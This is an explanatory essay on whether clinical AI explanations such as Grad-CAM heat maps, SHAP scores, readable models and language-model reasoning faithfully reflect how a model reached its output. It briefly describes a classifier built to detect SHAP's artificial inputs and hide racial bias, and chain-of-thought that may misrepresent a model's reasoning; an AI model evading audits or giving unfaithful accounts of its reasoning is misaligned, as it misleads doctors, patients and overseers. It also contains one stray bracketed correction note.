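# Whether clinical AI systems can give explanations that their users can check

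## What an explanation of a clinical AI output is meant to do

Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI), which here means programs that learned from past cases to read a scan, estimate a risk or answer a medical question in prose. Hardly anyone can follow the calculations inside these programs, so developers often add an explanation, which is anything shown beside the output that is intended to show why the system produced it. The explanation may be a coloured overlay on an image, a list of influential blood tests, a few paragraphs of reasoning or a set of links to sources. It is meant to help a clinician or patient catch a wrong output, or a right one that the system reached for a bad reason.

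### A marker in the corner of the film

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman with a fever is too weak to travel to the radiology department, so a technician X-rays her chest in bed with a portable scanner. The scanner leaves a small marker in the corner of the image. An AI model returns "pneumonia, 87%", and it based this result on the marker. The model was trained on X-rays from a hospital where staff used the portable scanner on the sickest patients, many of whom had pneumonia, so the marker predicted the diagnosis fairly well. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

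Suppose the system can show either a heat map or a written explanation. The heat map, an overlay marking the parts of the image that a method identifies as influencing the model, highlights the marker. The written explanation describes shadowing in the lower lobe of the left lung, as a radiologist would. Although the heat map looks absurd, it correctly shows what influenced the model, while the written explanation reads well but is false.

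Real models come close to this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained to identify the hospital system was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

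To test whether pneumonia models exploit such differences, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training data had 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from a third system, in Indiana. When the 5% was changed to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on new patients from those two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are rough, but a model that had partly learned to recognise the hospital would be expected to produce this pattern. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional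 Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that models that detect COVID-19 had a similar drop in performance on data from unfamiliar sources.

Zech and colleagues did not trace any single pneumonia reading to a marker; that part of the example is invented. The example is also simpler than reality. In an average NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heat map that accurately showed such a shortcut would highlight most of the image, and a doctor would learn little from it.

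### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing systems, is the usual reference for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model give its output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have both properties or only one.

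| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A heat map on a dense patch in the lower lobe, when that patch moved the model | A heat map on the scanner marker, when the marker moved the model |
| **Unfaithful** | A paragraph about shadowing in the lower lobe, when the marker moved the model | A heat map on the patient's shoulder, when the lower lobe moved the model |

These are extremes, and most explanations probably fall somewhere between them. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation may never exist, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and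 mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The doctor reading the paragraph about the lower lobe could make the same mistake.

Reading the explanation more carefully will not help her. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers judge how plausible an explanation is, so evidence of its faithfulness has to come from tests on the model itself.

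An explanation usually has two parts. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, separate the evidence a model produces from the meaning a person gives it. For example, highlighting over the lower lobe is evidence, and "the model detected pneumonia there" is an interpretation of it. That interpretation could be wrong even if the highlighting is in the right place, for instance if the model had responded to a tube that crosses the lobe.

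The woman in the ward bed may well have pneumonia, since patients who need a portable scanner often do. In that case the diagnosis is correct and the heat map on the marker is faithful, but the paragraph's account of the model is still false, even if her lower lobe really is shadowed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about medical chatbots, which may reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning or give a persuasive rationale for a wrong one. High accuracy on a test is therefore no evidence that the accompanying explanations are true.

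### Image classifiers, risk scores and language models

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of several labels. It treats the picture as a grid of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. During training, a procedure adjusts the settings of that arithmetic until the outputs match the labels on past images. The network in the pneumonia study shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and had just under seven million settings. A person who read through those settings would learn nothing about lungs. The typical explanation of a classifier's output is a heat map.

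A risk score uses entries in the patient's record, such as age, past diagnoses and blood results, to estimate the chance of an event such as death within a month. Some scores are short formulas that a doctor could work out on paper, while others combine too many inputs for anyone to do that. The explanation is usually a list of feature scores, which show how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. A risk estimate is hard to check against one patient's outcome, because a patient with a 20% risk of dying will probably survive even if the estimate is right.

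Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can take in a whole case history and reply with a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Their explanations are usually text too, either a chain-of-thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, or a self-explanation, which is the model's own account of why it gave an answer. Some add links to sources. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, note that the same question can produce a different answer on a second run, and that the written reasoning often lacks factual grounding. Because these models are good at writing plausible prose, the plausibility of their explanations is an especially poor guide to faithfulness.

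### What a user may want to settle

A doctor who sees the output "pneumonia, 87%" might ask whether it is right for this patient, whether the model reached it in a way that will hold for other patients, or whether the facts cited in it are true. Discussions of "explainable AI" tend not to distinguish these questions, although only the second calls for a faithful explanation.

The doctor can check whether the woman has pneumonia without knowing how the model works, by examining her, looking at the X-ray herself, ordering a CT scan or waiting a day. An unfaithful explanation might even help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing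 to do with how the system reached its answers. So a trial in which doctors do better with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful.

Readers can check the facts an explanation cites. If it mentions shadowing in the left lower lobe, a radiologist can look for it on the image. If a language model cites a potassium level or a guideline, the reader can open the record or the guideline. A false fact is a good reason to distrust the output, but even a fact that checks out may have played no part in producing the output.

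Neither the patient nor the record shows how the model reached its output. A doctor who learns that the marker raised the model's score knows that the 87% adds almost nothing to what the ward already knew, which was that this patient was too ill to leave her bed. The doctor also knows that someone with the same lungs who walked to the radiology department would probably have scored lower. A hospital can learn something about how the model works without an explanation by testing it on patients from elsewhere, as Zech and colleagues did. Such a test can show that something is wrong with how the model reaches its outputs, but not what is wrong or which of today's patients it affects.

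In each case the doctor needs scrutiny, a check that could lead her to reject the output. The paragraph about the lower lobe allows only a little scrutiny. She can look at the lobe and, if it is clear, reject the paragraph and perhaps the diagnosis too. But if the lobe happens to be hazy, she will accept the paragraph and not find out about the marker.

### Whether medicine needs explanations at all

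Not everyone accepts that the outputs of clinical AI must be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They identify the philosopher Alex London as the figurehead of the sceptics. London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy matters more than explanation.

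London starts from ordinary medicine, where the causes of disease are often uncertain and doctors use treatments without knowing why they work. Lithium is the most common example in this literature; paracetamol and metformin are others. Doctors are justified in using these drugs because they have worked in trials. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this was false. If insisting on explanation means accepting a less accurate model, more patients will have their diagnoses missed.

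The strongest objection that Blackman and Veerapen's review considers is that models work less reliably in new settings than drugs do. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, which requires developers to disclose how they built the model but not to explain individual outputs. The pneumonia study makes this look optimistic. Zech and colleagues did not notice that two departments used scanners of different makes until they went through the images by hand, and a table of patients' ages and sexes would not have revealed it.

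Testing a model at another hospital would not always catch a shortcut either. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues observe that a model that exploits common medical practice in this way might do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patient in an emergency department. Defenders of tested accuracy are right that the model should then be tested on untreated patients, but somebody has to suspect the tube first, and a faithful explanation is one way to raise that suspicion.

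Supporters and critics of explanation both cite a model that treated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. Supporters say the case shows that a black box (a model whose workings its users cannot understand) can hide such patterns. London replies that the model made no mistake, since it was meant to predict who dies under current practice, and that the danger lay in using it to decide who needs care. Both points seem correct. People had to inspect what the model used to see the pattern, and they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to understand it.

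[Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled: it should read "Both points seem correct: seeing the pattern took a look at what the model used, and understanding it took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma."]

Another objection is that reasons would be welcome, but present methods don't supply them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) discuss two of their points: explanations simplify, so they may obscure how the system works, and a heat map shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. Babic and colleagues more harshly call what users gain from after-the-fact rationales "ersatz understanding", as reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

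One answer, which Blackman and Veerapen accept despite their general scepticism, is that a simplified explanation can still be useful. The ideal gas law is a simplification, yet it explains how gases behave. This seems fair, but physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and doctors seldom know when a heat map does. Rizzo and colleagues demand that no black box go into use without an explanation mechanism, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had learned meaningful features. Doctors' lack of this knowledge weakens that demand too, since an unfaithful mechanism would make the scanner-marker model appear to have learned such features.

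The remaining argument for explanation is that it helps patients contest a decision. Ploug and Holm, in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, hold that patients have a right to contest AI medical decisions and that this right should determine how much a system must disclose. A patient who is told only the decision can disagree with it but has nothing specific to dispute. If she is also told the reasons, she may spot an error that no one else would. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who learns that a test result weighs heavily in the diagnosis and knows that she never had the test.

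Blackman and Veerapen reply that the reasons should come from the clinician, who makes the decision and treats the AI output as one piece of information among several. They conclude that explanation is unnecessary when a clinician decides, though they find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling. Gerdes (2025) sees a risk of "double paternalism" here, in which the physician follows an AI recommendation she cannot understand and the patient follows the physician. Experiments are needed to determine how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

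Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. A clinician needs an explanation only if she lacks other knowledge to draw on, but then she could not assess it. The scanner marker example suggests that partial knowledge can be enough. A junior doctor who cannot read the X-ray with any confidence still knows that a mark left by a machine is not a sign of pneumonia, so a faithful heat map highlighting the mark would be enough for her to disregard the 87% and call a radiologist.

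## Heat maps, feature scores and models with readable parts

The junior doctor's heat map was faithful only by assumption. The calculation behind a real heat map discards most of what happens inside the model, so someone has to test whether the map still describes the model accurately. The same is true of the feature scores that accompany risk estimates. Some developers avoid this by building models that people can read directly, though these have other problems.

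### How Grad-CAM works

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind many medical heat maps. The researchers designed it for convolutional networks, the kind of classifier that Zech and colleagues trained. These networks pass small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last set of feature maps, which respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects but still roughly preserve their position.

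Take the output "pneumonia". For every cell in every feature map, the method computes a gradient: how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

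Here $y^c$ is the score for diagnosis $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for diagnosis $c$, and $L^c$ is the heat map.

Suppose a network has two 2×2 feature maps. The first responds to hazy texture and has a weight of 0.5. Its top row is 0 and 0, and its bottom row is 4 and 2. The second responds to sharp straight edges and has a weight of −0.2. Its top row is 5 and 0, and its bottom row is 0 and 1. The weighted sum of the two maps is −1 and 0 in the top row, and 2 and 0.8 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM changes the −1 to 0 and colours the bottom-left cell most strongly.

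The top-left cell counted against pneumonia, so the heat map doesn't show it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because such cells probably belong to another category, and their maps located objects less well without this step. Dropping them makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a doctor might want to know that part of an X-ray lowered the score.

The map is also coarse. The pneumonia network's last feature maps were seven cells by seven, so on an X-ray 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software stretches the grid over the image and blends the colours between cells, producing a smooth outline that can look more precise than it is. The averaging also loses information, because Grad-CAM gives a pattern the same weight everywhere even if it matters in only one part of the image.

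Adding the maps together also hides which pattern produced each value. The 2 in the bottom-left cell came from haziness, but a filter for chest tubes could have produced the same 2 and the same colour. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore object that a heat map shows where a model responded but not what it responded to. It also doesn't show how sure the model is, as a surgeon complained in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*.

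### Shapley scores

Many feature scores come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. The inputs are added one at a time, and each input's score is how much the prediction changes when it is added, averaged over every possible order.

The first model below gives a patient with findings A and B a 60% risk. A patient with neither has a 10% risk.

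| Findings present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 20% | 30% |
| B only | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In the first model, A adds 10 points if it enters first (from 10% to 20%) and 30 points if it enters after B (from 30% to 60%). The average is 20, which is A's score. B adds 20 points if it enters first and 40 if it enters second, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to 50, exactly the gap between 10% and 60%. The general formula for input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

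$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are present.

On its own, A adds only 10 points. The other 10 points of its score come from its interaction with B. Together the two add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and Shapley's rule splits that extra 20 evenly. The list of scores doesn't show this. In the second model, A always adds 20 points and B always adds 30, with no interaction, yet the scores for this patient are the same. For a patient with A but not B, the first model gives a 20% risk and the second gives 30%, and a doctor who sees only "A: 20, B: 30" cannot tell which model she is using.

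The scores can be calculated exactly for two inputs, but 46 inputs form about 70 trillion groups, so in practice programs estimate the scores. The best-known program is SHAP, which *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) lists among the widely used methods in medicine.

It is harder to define what it means for an input to be absent. Most models need a value for every input, so the program fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the model's outputs. This can create patients who could not exist, such as one whose blood pressure is higher between heartbeats than during them. The training data included no such patients, so the model's output for them means little, but it still goes into the score. A program can avoid this by filling in only values that fit the rest of the record, but then an input that the model doesn't use can get a score just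 because it is correlated with one that it does.

Dishonest developers could exploit the impossible patients to hide a model's bias. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can be built to detect these artificial cases and make unbiased predictions for them. Their classifier discriminated by race on real cases, while SHAP attributed its decisions largely to harmless inputs.

### Testing heat maps against the model and against radiologists

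Heat maps lack the exact arithmetic of Shapley's rule, so researchers have had to devise tests for them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic ones. The team replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network the team randomized.

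In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a reader could have thought the map was sensible. The team compares such methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Its output looks much like some of the heat maps. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the ribs, the heart and any sharp-edged opacity, and a doctor might find the result quite convincing.

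Passing the randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model in some way, but not that it represents the model correctly. Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because the result depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing two objects each, with one network trained to recognise the first object and another trained to recognise the second. On this task Guided Backpropagation passed, because it highlighted whichever object determined the label.

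Another approach is to compare heat maps with what radiologists see. A 2022 study tested seven heat-map methods this way on CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference was 24% worse than the second group's on average, and 76% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on small and irregular findings, as one would expect given its coarse grid.

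The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, scoring 0.969 out of 1. Yet the hottest point of the heat map fell on the device in only about 36% of the images that had one. Either the model used something other than the device, or the map showed incorrectly what the model used. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline cannot show which is true, because agreement with a radiologist measures only how plausible the map is.

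Newer papers still overstate what clinicians' agreement with a heat map shows. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier published in 2026, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the ratings don't cover misclassified images, where a warning would have been useful. Even in this favourable sample, the clinicians judged that the map focused on an artefact 9% of the time. Accurate heat maps are harder to produce for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

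### Whether newer work has solved the problem

Recent research has improved the tests of heat maps more than the maps themselves. A common test of faithfulness, the deletion test, removes parts of the image in the order the heat map ranks them, most important first. If the ranking is right, the model's confidence should fall quickly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied this test to heat maps of breast MRI scans. The model was a transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and computes attention, which is how much each patch should draw on the others.

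The results depended heavily on how the researchers removed patches from the scan. They scored each method by the model's average confidence over the whole deletion, so lower was better. When they painted the patches black, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, little or no better than the 0.355 for removing patches at random. When they instead excluded the patches from the attention calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512. Painting patches black probably hid this difference because a scan with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever squares are black.

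Poolpol and colleagues prefer the second procedure, which seems right because it removes a patch without adding anything strange. By that measure, Grad-CAM tied for first with a method built for transformers. HiResCAM, a variant that drops the averaging step and is meant to be more faithful, did clearly worse, at 0.417. The study covers only one model, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may not apply to other models, though the warning about the test probably does.

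Heat maps look worse for language models that accept images. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied several such models on chest X-rays. They hid patches of each image one at a time, recorded how much the model's answer shifted, and compared the result with the attention map that such a system might show its user. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.05 to −0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On a second dataset it was about 0.06. These values are close to zero, so the maps gave almost no information about which patches mattered. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any influence to explain.

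Two ordinary classifiers with Grad-CAM served as a comparison, and their maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly but only modestly better than shuffled maps did. The hottest point lay inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for one of these classifiers, compared with 44% to 51% for the best MedGemma maps. This makes the occlusion result more worrying, because it means a map can highlight the right anatomy fairly often without showing what drove the answer.

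In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report plausibility and fidelity (their word for faithfulness) as separate scores. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the framework is not FDA policy. The framework also scores consistency, which is whether the explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly, and usefulness, which only studies with clinicians can measure. They demonstrated all the scores except usefulness on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had a lesion in an exactly known position. The heat-map method Ablation CAM scored higher than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The maps fluctuated when the radiation dose changed, even though the model's accuracy held steady.

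Separate scores are an advance over a single rating of quality, but the framework applies them in a questionable order. A method must pass on plausibility before its fidelity is tested. If a model relies on a scanner marker, a perfectly faithful method would highlight the marker and fail on plausibility, so its fidelity would never be tested. Lago and colleagues describe such a case, in which a map correctly exposes a flawed classifier by highlighting patient information in the background. Testing fidelity first, or testing on models known to be sound, would solve this problem. The framework also sets no pass marks. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of 124 studies, reports that standard tests of any kind remain scarce.

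### What auditors can do with heat maps

An imperfect heat map is much more useful to an auditor, someone who examines a model before or during its use, than to a doctor. The auditor can look at hundreds of maps, form a suspicion and test it by other means, whereas the doctor sees one map for one patient and has to act on it.

Zech and colleagues worked this way when they studied how a network recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. They used a forerunner of Grad-CAM on 100 X-rays from the NIH. The plain maps were little help because most of a typical image helped identify the hospital. The corners stood out on average, so the team subtracted the mean from individual maps to see only the strongest regions, and the metal token appeared. A ward doctor with an ordinary display would not have seen it so clearly.

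They also ran a check that needed no heat map. A model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on pooled data from the two hospitals. The real network scored 0.931 on the same data, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each hospital separately. Much of its pooled score could therefore have come from telling the hospitals apart.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied the approach to COVID-19. They suspected what their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls worst-case confounding. Here, all the images with a disease come from one source and all those without it from another, so a model can succeed by recognising the source. Because training involves chance, a single model's behaviour might have been a fluke, so they built and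 audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images. When the team altered X-rays, for instance by exchanging the markers of two images, the outputs shifted, which supported their suspicion.

Like Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut. They go further and conclude that explanation methods should be required before clinical use. Their study supports the use of these methods by auditors with time and many images more than it supports showing the maps to doctors.

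Auditors would miss some shortcuts too. Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped their COVID-19 images to the lungs, which removed corner markers, but the models still learned to recognise the source of the data. The cue may have been the patient's posture or traces left by a particular X-ray machine. A heat map from such a model can only highlight lung, so it would look reasonable.

### Additive models

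All these methods try to describe a model from outside after training. An additive model makes that unnecessary, because its calculation is simple enough to display in full. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the values:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + \sum f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $b$ is a starting value, and $f_1$ might be a curve that shows how the score rises with age. The terms with two inputs cover selected pairs that interact, and a final step converts the score into a probability. A user can plot every curve, and the curves cannot be unfaithful to the model because they are the model. If findings A and B were inputs, a model of this kind that worked directly in percentage points would list 10 points for A, 20 for B and another 20 for having both, a breakdown that the Shapley scores did not show.

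A pneumonia study from the 1990s shows the value of readable models. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was among the most accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients. A separate system that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers feared that the network had learned this and other patterns that nobody could see.

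Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with an additive model of 46 inputs. Users could see that the asthma term lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which probably also reflect faster or more intensive care. A doctor who recognises the problem can delete the asthma term or redraw it. Doing this after training is safer than leaving asthma out of the training data, because without it, other inputs that go with asthma could absorb its effect unnoticed.

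A readable curve can mislead on its own when two inputs are closely correlated, because training can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily. Rizzo and colleagues reject a sharp line between readable models and black boxes because how well people understand a model depends on how much they can keep in mind. A doctor on a night shift will look at two or three curves, far fewer than the 46 an auditor can study over a week.

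### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, as age does and the brightness of one pixel does not. Koh and colleagues adapted the idea to images in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model. They named the features in advance instead of searching a finished network for ones that people can name. One part of the model estimates a list of findings from the image, and a second part computes the diagnosis from that list alone. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

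For the woman in the ward bed, such a model might report "consolidation 0.9, pleural effusion 0.1" and derive an 87% chance of pneumonia from those scores. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid, and an effusion is fluid around the lung. The doctor looks at the X-ray and sees no consolidation. She sets the 0.9 to 0, the second part of the model recalculates, and the chance of pneumonia drops to perhaps 20%. In the knee study, correcting just two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. A heat map does not permit this kind of scrutiny, which is possible here because the explanation consists of claims the doctor can check and the diagnosis depends on them.

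She can check whether the finding is present and how it leads to the diagnosis, but not how the first part of the model arrived at the finding. The scanner marker could still have raised the consolidation estimate without her knowing.

The second part can also receive information that the named findings don't describe, because the first part usually passes on a probability rather than a plain yes or no. The first part might learn to output 0.93 for consolidation on portable X-rays and 0.90 on others, and the second might learn to treat 0.93 as a sign of a very sick patient. The screen would still show "consolidation". If the doctor changed the figure to 1, she would erase that signal, and the diagnosis could change for a reason unrelated to the finding she was correcting.

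Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and had to separate odd from even digits in images that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both questions was always no, so the second part of the model should have done no better than chance. It did better by using the precise probabilities. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept prevents most of this leakage, but it also discards information about how uncertain the findings are and tends to make the diagnosis less accurate.

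### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models and that researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the model completely would be a copy of it, so nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation is wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She illustrates the weakness of heat maps with a photograph of a dog, for which the "Siberian husky" map looks almost the same as the "transverse flute" map.

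Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Barbosa and colleagues write that the most accurate models in health care are opaque ones based on deep learning. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data whose inputs already have a meaning. She argues that for most such problems, many different models perform about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. If she is right, London's choice between accuracy and explanation seldom arises for risk scores.

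Measurements on tabular data (rows of patients and columns of values) mostly suggest that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. On the pneumonia data, the additive model of Caruana and colleagues scored 0.857, while a random forest, a standard black box, scored 0.846. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Few of those datasets were medical, but they are much more like the records used to calculate a risk score than like a scan.

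The evidence on images is thinner and less favourable. In the original concept bottleneck study, the readable model graded knees slightly better than an ordinary network, but at best it misidentified about 20% of bird species images, compared with 17% or 18% for the ordinary network. The difference is probably because doctors already use the knee findings for grading. If the list of findings omits something important, the model either lacks that information or leaks it through its scores for other findings. A leaky model's accuracy therefore understates how much accuracy would be lost by making the model truly readable. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends readable designs "where feasible", including concept bottlenecks for features such as the spiky edge of a tumour. Training a concept bottleneck requires someone to label each finding in a large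 number of images, which takes far more of a radiologist's time than recording the diagnosis.

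## How language models produce written explanations

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a language model does not have to compute its diagnosis from the findings it shows the user, so it can write reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. The risk depends on the model and on when the explanation appears.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to hospital with a fever, a cough and pain when he breathes in. His family doctor's letter ends with "query pulmonary embolism", meaning a possible blood clot in the lung. A language model receives the letter and the ward notes and answers "pulmonary embolism". It would have answered "pneumonia" without the last line of the letter, so a faithful explanation would have to mention that line.

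### Reasons written after the answer and before it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a calculation over all the text so far, including its own output. Text can therefore influence later tokens but not earlier ones.

If the doctor asks the model to explain an answer it has already given, the self-explanation cannot have contributed to that answer. The two are linked only because the same model writes both from the same case and can reuse some of the internal numbers it computed for the answer. Those numbers may hold traces of the letter's effect, but the model could also write an argument for a clot without using them, as it could if a student had proposed the diagnosis. That argument would probably cite the pain on breathing in and leave out the letter.

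A chain-of-thought comes before the answer, so the model computes the answer partly from it. If the chain contains "one calf is swollen, which favours a clot", that sentence can make "pulmonary embolism" more likely, just as a sentence in the notes would. This makes a chain-of-thought a better candidate for a faithful explanation than anything written afterwards. It can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, because the model also computes the answer directly from the case, including the letter, without going through the written steps. The answer may even be largely settled before the first step. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a study of models' internal states during reasoning, suggests that on simple tasks the early states may already contain the gist of the answer.

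### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Doctors using the leading commercial models don't see the raw chain-of-thought. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, listed no setting that returns it for Claude. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's guide from the same month, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, also rules out access to the raw reasoning. An earlier version from June, *Reasoning models*, describes summaries that developers can switch on. Google's September guide to Gemini 3 describes only optional summaries.

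These guides cover the interfaces that other companies use to build products, so the firm that sold the hospital its software decides whether a doctor sees a summary of the model's reasoning or nothing. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can still read the full reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains for one such model.

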